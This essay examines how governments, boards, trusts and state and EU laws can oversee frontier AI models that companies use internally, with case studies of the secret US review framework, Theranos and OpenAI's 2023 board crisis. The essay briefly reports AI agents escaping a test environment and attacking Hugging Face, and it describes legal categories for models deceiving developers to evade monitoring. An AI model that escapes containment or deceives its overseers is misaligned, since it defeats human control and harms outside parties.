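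Some of them leaked within days. People briefed on the framework told reporters that it covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer doesn't publish) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework doesn't clearly define either of those last two terms. The government would store the models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. If companies follow that advice, staff could use a model internally for months before the government's testers saw it, and a company that never released the model might not submit it at all.

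Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the first batch of 132 pages arrived within two weeks, with nearly everything blacked out. The two sides then reached an agreement on the case, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

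In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, refused to release any of the 30 records on the AI pre-release review framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its list of the withheld records, which total 60 pages. They are the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July; a draft of the executive order, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority; and 28 messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners.

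The government's statements about the framework are hard to reconcile. It cited the FOIA exemption for national security, which covers only properly classified information. But in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. He may have been careless, or the document may contain some classified passages. Someone may also have classified it later, although after a FOIA request the 2009 order permits this only under the direction of senior officials. The agencies say they can't separate and release any part of the seven pages.

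The framework does poorly on the first question of the test. The White House offices that designed it also decide what the public may know about it. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the NSA's director makes the final decision on whether a model crosses the classified threshold. She adds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress.

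There is also no evidence that anyone independent has read it. Protect Democracy said in September that Congress had not seen the rules. Even the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models has stopped publishing research, and officials recently asked it to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

Releasing some of the material would do a specific harm. Hickok accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can and can't detect, but Protect Democracy says it does not want the benchmark or the thresholds. The government says it is withholding the trusted partners' names because they come from confidential customer lists. A better reason would be that thieves could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful model to pick targets. Neither reason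 justifies hiding the criteria for choosing the partners. For the framework itself, the letter warns of "grave damage to national security", but Bot Mutiny's account of the letter does not explain how seven pages of procedure would cause that.

For decades, governments have published some parts of their export controls and kept others secret. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that US rules publish the thresholds that bring a product under control, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials keep their methods of assessment classified. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than 25 organisations from left and right similarly accept that officials may need to withhold some portions of the framework, but want its standards, requirements and structure made public. Senators suggested a way to do this in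 the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which requests an unclassified answer on the standards, with a classified annex if necessary.

Bot Mutiny reports no end date for the secrecy. Protect Democracy argues that the information becomes outdated within weeks because officials reapply the rules to every new model.

The framework determines who gets a model first, and Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* thinks there isn't much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the government's real aim is a head start on new hacking abilities. He may be right about the science, but the developers left out have reason to care about the rules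 even if the tests are primitive.

The framework was still secret at the start of December 2026, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions when it reported on the letter in early November. The judge could read all 60 pages in private in an hour or two. Congress may see the framework before the judge does. Democrats won both chambers in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised oversight of AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January, the chairs will be able to issue subpoenas.

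### Theranos and the locked laboratory

Companies can't classify documents, but they can call them trade secrets. Theranos, a start-up that investors valued at about $9 billion, claimed that it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Its own device handled only about a dozen kinds of test, often unreliably, and the company ran most of the others on modified machines from manufacturers such as Siemens.

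Theranos used secrecy to hide problems with its blood-testing devices from the people best placed to notice them. Employees signed strict confidentiality agreements. When the pharmacy chain Walgreens was considering a partnership, it sent a laboratory expert, but Theranos would not let him see the laboratory. A government inspector who visited in 2013 saw the rooms with the commercial machines but not the downstairs room with the company's own devices, which managers had told staff not to enter or leave during the visit. An AI company could similarly hide a model by not telling an overseer that it exists.

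At her trial in 2021, Holmes testified that the company had hidden its use of other makers' machines because the modifications were a trade secret. The claim had some basis, since a competitor might have copied the modifications. But a competitor could not have copied anything from a table showing how often the tests gave the right answer, and doctors and patients needed that table. The claim protected a method, but it also hid a fact about the tests' capability that would have ended the business. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, and a judge sentenced her to more than eleven years in prison.

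Many honest companies guard trade secrets as closely as Theranos did, so secrecy alone is poor evidence of fraud. Theranos's customers could have their blood tested again elsewhere, and some did, but nobody outside an AI company can run a second test on a model that only its staff can use.

Inspectors returned to Theranos's laboratory in September 2015 after a former employee wrote to their agency, and this time they examined the company's own devices. They found problems that put patients in immediate danger, and Theranos later voided two years of results from its device. The company's directors, who had included two former secretaries of state, had the legal right to ask questions all along. James Mattis, a retired general on the board, testified that he had not known the company was running tests on other makers' machines.

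## What a board of directors can see: OpenAI in 2023

Theranos's directors could have demanded the laboratory's test records at any time, but there is little sign that they did. OpenAI's directors asked questions in 2022 and 2023 but still learned of several important events by accident. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned five days later. This clash has left more evidence than any other between an AI company's board and its management.

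### What directors may demand

OpenAI, Anthropic and most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a director can examine a company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. If managers refuse, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court. The company then has to prove that the director's purpose is improper, whereas a shareholder who wants records has to prove that the purpose is proper. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) the court held that a company generally can't withhold even its lawyers' confidential advice from a director, with a few exceptions, such as when the director and the company are openly in dispute.

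A chief executive can't lawfully refuse to show a director an unreleased model's test results just because they are secret. Directors have a duty to keep the company's secrets, and a judge can attach conditions to an inspection, such as requiring the director to read the material on site. But a director's right to inspect records covers only those that exist and that the director knows to ask for, so it doesn't help if managers haven't mentioned a model or nobody has run a test.

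Delaware judges also expect directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports problems such as lawbreaking to them. The rule comes from a judge's 1996 opinion in a shareholder suit and is named after Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Directors can be liable if they never try to set up such a system, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it.

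Two later cases applied the rule to the main danger in a company's business. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had seen positive tests for years, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit go ahead. In 2021 a judge let a similar suit go ahead over Boeing, whose board had no committee for aircraft safety when two Boeing planes crashed and killed 346 people. The directors' insurers later agreed to pay $237.5 million.

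An AI company's board that got no regular reports on its internal models would look much like Blue Bell's. But shareholders have to show bad faith, and most of these suits fail. Judges have mainly applied the rule to lawbreaking, and in 2023 few laws governed what a company did with an unreleased model. OpenAI's board also governed a nonprofit, which had no shareholders to bring such a suit, so enforcement would mostly have fallen to the state's attorney general.

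Even a conscientious director depends on executives for information. Outside directors usually have other jobs and meet several times a year, and managers write the papers they read. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. This protection is sensible, since nobody would join a board that had to check every number, but it also gives directors little reason to check. A board can hire its own experts, but it has to suspect a problem first.

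### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

In a statement published on 17 November, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason for Altman's dismissal. The directors had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with them, which hindered their work, but they gave no examples. The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of CSET, the Georgetown research centre.

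Toner gave some details in May 2024 on a podcast, the TED AI Show. She accused Altman of years of withholding information and misrepresenting events, and in some cases of "outright lying" (Fortune, 2024). She also said he had given the board inaccurate information several times about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could hardly know how well these worked. In March 2025 the journalist Keach Hagey added more details in the Wall Street Journal. The table combines the two accounts with the replies.

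| What happened | How directors found out | Reply, or gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 | They saw it on Twitter | Two later directors wrote that it ran on a model customers had already used for more than eight months |
| Microsoft tried out an early GPT-4 in India before the two companies' joint safety board had reviewed the test | An employee stopped a director in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting | Microsoft first denied that the test used GPT-4, then confirmed it and said that approval came later |
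| Altman said that the joint safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features | Toner asked for the paperwork, which showed approval for one | The paperwork isn't public |
| Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies | A director overheard it at a dinner party | OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said that he had no financial interest in the fund |

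Toner made her discovery by requesting the paperwork, but the other discoveries in these cases depended on luck. Her success suggests that directors should have asked for records more often.

The India test matters most for internal models, because GPT-4 was still unreleased. According to Courthouse News, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the test went ahead without initial safety or board approval. She thought it showed that OpenAI wasn't upholding its safety processes. The TechCrunch article *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the test was one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. The test is also the best-supported item in the table, because Campbell testified to it and Microsoft confirmed it to the New York Times in June 2024, after a Microsoft spokesman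 had denied it.

The later directors have a point about ChatGPT. It added a chat interface to technology OpenAI was already selling, and hardly anyone at the company expected it to be so popular. The board might still have expected to be told about it, but its surprise doesn't show that managers hid a model's abilities.

### The memo and the five days

Sutskever told Musk's lawyers under oath on 1 October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo after the independent directors (those who didn't work for OpenAI) asked him for screenshots. The memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever sent it only to those directors, in a self-deleting message in case it leaked. He didn't send it to Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of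 the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

OpenAI's lawyer then asked Sutskever how much of this he knew firsthand. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misreporting to Murati the view of Jason Kwon, the company's lawyer, on whether GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model, needed to go before the safety board. Sutskever had never asked Kwon about this, and he didn't know whether the model had gone before the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He had suggested several people in the memo for directors to talk to, but he didn't know whether anyone had talked to them.

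In recorded sworn testimony that the jury saw in May 2026, Murati said that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Her testimony supports the general charge, but it came two and a half years after the directors needed it.

Within three days of the dismissal, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman. By Sutskever's account, the board briefly discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Late on 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board that kept only D'Angelo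 from the old one.

### OpenAI's answer

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. They found that the previous board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. They also found that the board had moved too fast, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

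After Toner's podcast, the new chairman, Bret Taylor, repeated these findings and said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject. Altman had written in March that he should have handled a disagreement with a director with more grace and care.

WilmerHale's conclusion and Toner's account contradict each other less than they seem to. A director can lose trust in a chief executive over what he said about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is dangerous. Toner's complaint was about whether the board could find out if products were safe. Outsiders cannot check how the lawyers dealt with that complaint, because OpenAI never published the full report. Sutskever had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Larry Summers, the two directors who oversaw the review, but said he was too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

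In Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Its lawyers also got Campbell to say that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. But Musk had sued over what he called stealing a charity, so the jury didn't have to decide whether Altman had been candid with his board.

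### Q*, a claim about an unreleased system

On 22 November 2023, hours after the deal for Altman's return, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters the letter was one of several reasons for Altman's dismissal. Some staff thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough. Its model could solve mathematical problems only at the level of a schoolchild, but researchers hoped it would improve with more computing power. Reuters hadn't seen the letter and couldn't verify what the model could do.

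The denials didn't all address the same claims. Reuters said Murati had acknowledged both the project and the letter in a message to staff. A spokesperson said the message only warned staff about news stories and didn't confirm them. The Verge, a technology news site, quoted a person familiar with the matter who said the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in Altman's removal. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive, had already written that the directors didn't remove Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. A week after the Reuters report, Altman declined to discuss Q* and called the report an "unfortunate leak", which suggests it wasn't invented.

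Q* was almost certainly real. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry, and in September the company released o1, its first reasoning model, which grew out of that work. The researchers excited about Q* had spotted something important about ten months before the public could try it. But no copy of their letter is known to be public, nobody has put their name to it, and its wording and its effect on the directors remain unproven. The parts of Sutskever's memo that OpenAI's lawyer went through with him were about dishonesty, rivalry and retaliation, and did not mention a discovery.

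One on-the-record sentence from any of the four directors could have settled whether the letter reached them. Without it, outsiders could not separate a real research result from an unsupported story about why Altman lost his job. The early reports were also a poor guide to danger, because they described a model doing school mathematics when the important fact was that the method behind it would scale.

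### Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024 he said on the Dwarkesh Patel podcast that he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights or main research secrets. After what he called a major security incident, he gave the memo to a couple of directors. By his account, the directors pressed management about security, management was very unhappy with him, and HR gave him a formal warning.

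OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner said he had sent three outside researchers a document about preparing for advanced AI, with the sensitive parts removed, and that the company objected to a line about its planning dates. He also said he was told that the security memo was why he was fired rather than warned again.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised but that they hadn't led to his departure. She disputed his description of the company's security and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. Her account fits the break-in of early 2023, which staff heard about that April. Aschenbrenner described an incident that happened weeks after he wrote his memo, so he and the spokesperson may have been talking about different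 events.

Both sides agree that he raised security concerns, and OpenAI disputes only why he lost his job. If his account is right, the board got useful information from an employee and acted on it, and he lost his job over the contact. California has since given some legal protection to AI staff who report catastrophic risks, but a director who hears from a single worried employee still has to protect that person while checking the claim.

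### Not told, unable to judge or unable to act

A board can fail because managers don't tell it enough, because it can't judge what they tell it, or because it can't enforce its decisions. The evidence from OpenAI supports each of these explanations to a different degree.

There is good evidence that directors lacked information about safety reviews. The India test is well established, and Hagey's account of the three features is specific, although it rests on her reporting. There is no public evidence that Altman hid the existence of a model from the board. The directors were well aware of GPT-4 before its release, and Sutskever, who ran the research, was one of them. But the directors didn't know how staff and partners used the model or who had approved it. Customers can't see this even after a release, so nobody else was going to find it out for the board.

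The evidence is mixed on whether the directors could judge what they were told. Sutskever could judge the research as well as anyone. But Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in the autumn of 2022, said a year later that he had taken his worries about the model to a director who had seen a demonstration but never used it. The director was confident of getting access on request. Labenz said OpenAI then dropped him from the testing programme. Sutskever testified that the board rushed because it was inexperienced "in board matters". McCauley testified that she increasingly doubted whether the nonprofit board was meaningfully overseeing the business, according to Piedmont Exedra. The main thing the directors lacked was somebody independent who could check whether a chief executive's statement about a safety review was true, which takes no great knowledge of AI.

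The board's clearest failure was its inability to act. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and WilmerHale agreed that doing so was within their discretion. But employees stood to make large sums from a planned share sale, Microsoft offered them jobs, and the directors had prepared no explanation to counter these incentives. The directors were partly responsible for this. They feared that Altman would stop them if he found out, so they gathered evidence in private and never put it to him. Hagey reported that they also felt unable to reveal how much of it came from Murati. When staff asked for reasons, the directors gave almost none.

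Better information earlier might have helped the board more than greater power. With a monthly list of every model that staff are using, including the date of first use and the status of its safety reviews, directors can catch a false statement without relying on luck and challenge it in a meeting long before anybody considers a dismissal.

### OpenAI's safety committee since then

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left in September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profit, and agreed conditions with Delaware's attorney general. The committee stays with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the business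 and can remove them. The committee can order safeguards up to and including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow the release. The committee's chair has no seat on the board of the business but may attend board meetings and receives the same papers as the directors.

This fixes some of what went wrong in 2023. A committee with one subject can ask for the same documents every month, and it can delay a product without dismissing anyone. But its explicit power to halt applies to releases, so it might never cover a model that OpenAI doesn't plan to release. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models and might be able to order safeguards for internal use, but OpenAI has published nothing that clearly requires the committee's consent before staff start using a new model. The committee also still depends on staff to tell it which models exist.

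Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, giving the committee a member who can judge what he hears. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there is a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is striking because most of what his committee sees will be confidential.

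### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It has explained that this didn't seem enough, because the form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them answerable to it. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special share. The share's main use is to elect directors.

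The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust's share elects four of the seven directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a more complicated arrangement. The trust elects three directors directly, and other shareholders elect three more in a vote where the founders hold a majority. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the founders, sits on that committee. If the founders and the trust disagreed while the seventh seat was empty, each side could count on three directors.

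Anthropic's trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself. It would have to replace its directors with others willing to do it, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

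In 2023 employees and investors overturned a decision by OpenAI's board, even though the board had every formal power. Anthropic's founders have protected themselves from investors, but the trust has no similar protection from the founders. Whether that is a weakness depends on whom one trusts. The founders may well care more about safety than any trustee, and a chief executive who cares about safety would welcome a structure that makes him hard to remove. But the structure doesn't help outsiders check how much the founders care about safety.

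Directors whom the trust elects have the full right under Delaware law to inspect the company's records. The trustees don't sit on the board, and as shareholders they have a narrower right unless their agreement with Anthropic gives them more. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both know how large organisations handle risk, and Narasimhan's industry has to show regulators its trial data before it sells a drug. Neither is an AI researcher, so they will need outside help to judge things like how much a model is speeding up research. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026, also provides for a board committee.

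### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Listed companies must publish audited accounts and report certain events quickly. For example, they must report a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The chief executive and the finance chief must certify every quarter that they have a system for getting important information to them. Somebody inside Anthropic therefore has to check regularly whether anything has happened that investors would want to know, which might include a model escaping its restrictions.

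None of this requires a company to announce an unreleased model. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that investors can sue for fraud over a company's silence only if the silence made a statement misleading. This gives a listed company a reason to word its claims about AI research carefully, and perhaps to make fewer of them.

Nasdaq requires most listed companies to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board. The exemption allows Daniela Amodei to sit on the committee that must approve the seventh director.

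Listing on a stock exchange makes it easier for shareholders to sue. Under Delaware law, they normally need to own 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares to sue over neglect of its public purpose. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so 2% would have cost $22 billion. A pension fund or a rich individual could easily buy $2 million worth, or about 24,100 shares. Judges defer heavily to directors in such cases, and few shareholders would win. But any shareholder can now also bring a Caremark claim, and a suit that survives its early stages lets lawyers demand documents about what the directors knew, much as Musk's lawyers got Sutskever to talk about his memo.

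OpenAI's business has private investors but is not yet publicly traded. Altman said in September that the company wouldn't rush to list (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By November it was reportedly preparing to list in 2027 (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*).

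## Confidential reports to governments on internal use

Securities law protects investors, but most of the people an internal AI model could harm don't own shares in the company that built it. Only a government can require the company to report for their benefit. California was the first US state to require AI companies to report on models they use themselves, and New York and the European Union have overlapping rules. Most of what companies send stays confidential. This addresses much of the security argument for secrecy, but the public has to trust that the officials who receive the reports can understand and use them.

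### Which companies California covers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The statute, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two size thresholds.

Only "large frontier developers" have to report on internal use. A company is one if it has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and its revenue together with that of its parent and sister companies passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including later fine-tuning. A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 calculations a second at peak and a third of that in practice, would need about 35 days to do that many.

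A company with no customers can therefore train the strongest model in the world without having to report to California on how its staff use it. Safe Superintelligence, for example, would be exempt for as long as it has little or no revenue. It would still have to report a critical safety incident, but it could not be fined under SB 53 for failing to, because the law's fines apply only to large developers.

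### What the company has to write

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it handles catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a biological or similar weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

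Two of the framework's ten required topics are about internal use. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. A third topic is the security of unreleased weights. The company chooses its own thresholds and methods, so a weak framework can meet the requirements, but breaking a published promise is a violation.

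California's SB 53 requires a company to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. SB 53 doesn't require a new assessment each quarter, so if a company's framework provides for one a year, three of its four quarterly summaries could contain nothing new. The law also doesn't specify what a summary must include, such as the models' names, test scores or tasks. A company could describe the risk from "our internal models" without mentioning that it had a much better new one. A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is a violation, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

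Legislators weakened the bill when they amended it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they dropped a requirement that companies publish their risk assessments for internal models, cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they caused actual harm.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

A company has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form has to record whether the incident involved internal use. But SB 53 counts only four things as critical safety incidents:

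- Somebody gets at the weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

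Only the deception category covers incidents that have not caused harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model, the company wouldn't have to tell California until someone was hurt. It is odd that companies can keep such a theft secret, since theft of the weights is the main danger they cite when they ask for secrecy.

The first big test came in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That is easy to understand for three of the four categories, since there were no reports of deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The deception category is more debatable, because its exception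 is for tests designed to bring out deception, and the agents were taking a hacking test.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted his earlier and stronger bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The simplest fix would be to require companies to report any theft of model weights and any escape from a test environment, whether or not anyone is harmed. Incident reports are meant to let officials act before the next incident, and officials can't do that if companies only have to report after someone is hurt.

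### Who gets to read the reports

A company publishing a document under SB 53 may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This is better than an unexplained redaction, because readers at least learn that something is missing. But the company decides what to remove, the secrecy has no end date, and nobody independent has to read the original. SB 53 also doesn't expressly let the Office of Emergency Services demand the full text, so the five-year rule mainly helps an attorney general who is already investigating.

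The internal-use summaries need no redaction, because the company writes them and the public never sees them. Like incident reports, they are exempt from California's public records law. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

Kwon and Casper read SB 53 as letting officials pass companies' reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government. The clause they cite mentions incident reports and reports from employees, but not the internal-use summaries. From January 2027 the office must also produce a yearly report, but it covers only incidents, in anonymised and aggregated form. An official who read something alarming in a summary would have no clear instruction to tell anyone.

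A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, which has $500 million in revenue, and a much smaller share for the companies with the strongest models.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. California had also cut SB 53's maximum fine by a factor of ten before the bill became law.

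What remains of New York's RAISE Act is close to a copy of California's SB 53. Kwon and Casper found nearly identical provisions on internal use in the two laws, including the confidential summary every three months and the undefined word "extensively". The main difference is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York also requires large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. But RAISE has no whistleblower protections, and it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A company whose researchers and computers are all elsewhere might argue that the law doesn't cover a model it has never released.

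New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so no company has yet had to send the state a summary. Registration began in November 2026 (WXXI News, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, 2026).

### When European law reaches a model nobody sells

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system, which people use, separately from the general-purpose model inside it. A company has duties for a system once it sells the system or "puts it into service", which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it for the company's "own use". Kwon and Casper, drawing on work by Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, conclude that a company puts an internal AI system into service when it gives the system to its staff in the EU. It is less clear whether this applies when staff use the system only in San Francisco.

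Two exemptions might apply. The first covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper think it doesn't help a company whose staff already rely on the system, because the system is then already in service. The second covers systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper would apply it, for example, to a model that safety researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not to one that speeds up work on the next commercial product. No court has ruled on either reading.

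The rules for models are less clear. The Act covers a general-purpose model when its maker places it on the market, but doesn't mention models that the maker only uses itself. Under Recital 97, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, a model should count as placed on the market if its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff rarely use a model on its own, since they need tools and access to the company's code, so Kwon and Casper think most models used internally would qualify.

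But the same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It then says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the rules, and the Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Finally, the recital leaves out models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. A frontier model that handles a company's accounts is probably covered, but a company could claim the last exception for the most important internal use, developing the next model.

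The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. For the riskiest models, signatories write a general policy, called a framework, and a Model Report on each model with test results and a justification of its safety.

Kwon and Casper write that European regulators mostly see only the framework for internal systems, because the detailed report is due when a company places a model on the market. Charnock and colleagues write that the report must describe how the company has used the model, including in developing other models. Both can be true because the report covers internal use that happened before it was due. Suppose the makers of Heron, the invented model that staff had used for eight weeks, start selling it in Europe. They then owe a report that covers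 those eight weeks. If they keep Heron internal for two years first, the regulator reads about those two years only afterwards. If they never sell it, they may never have to report on it.

Kwon and Casper's reading of Recital 97 may imply that companies must file the detailed report even for models used only internally. If a model counts as placed on the market once staff use it in a working system, the report should fall due then too, though Kwon and Casper don't take their argument that far. Until the Commission or a court decides, companies have every reason to prefer the reading under which they owe no report.

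| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine report on internal use | Summary of risk assessments every three months | The same, from 2027 | Part of the Model Report, due when the model goes on the market |
| Deadline after a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
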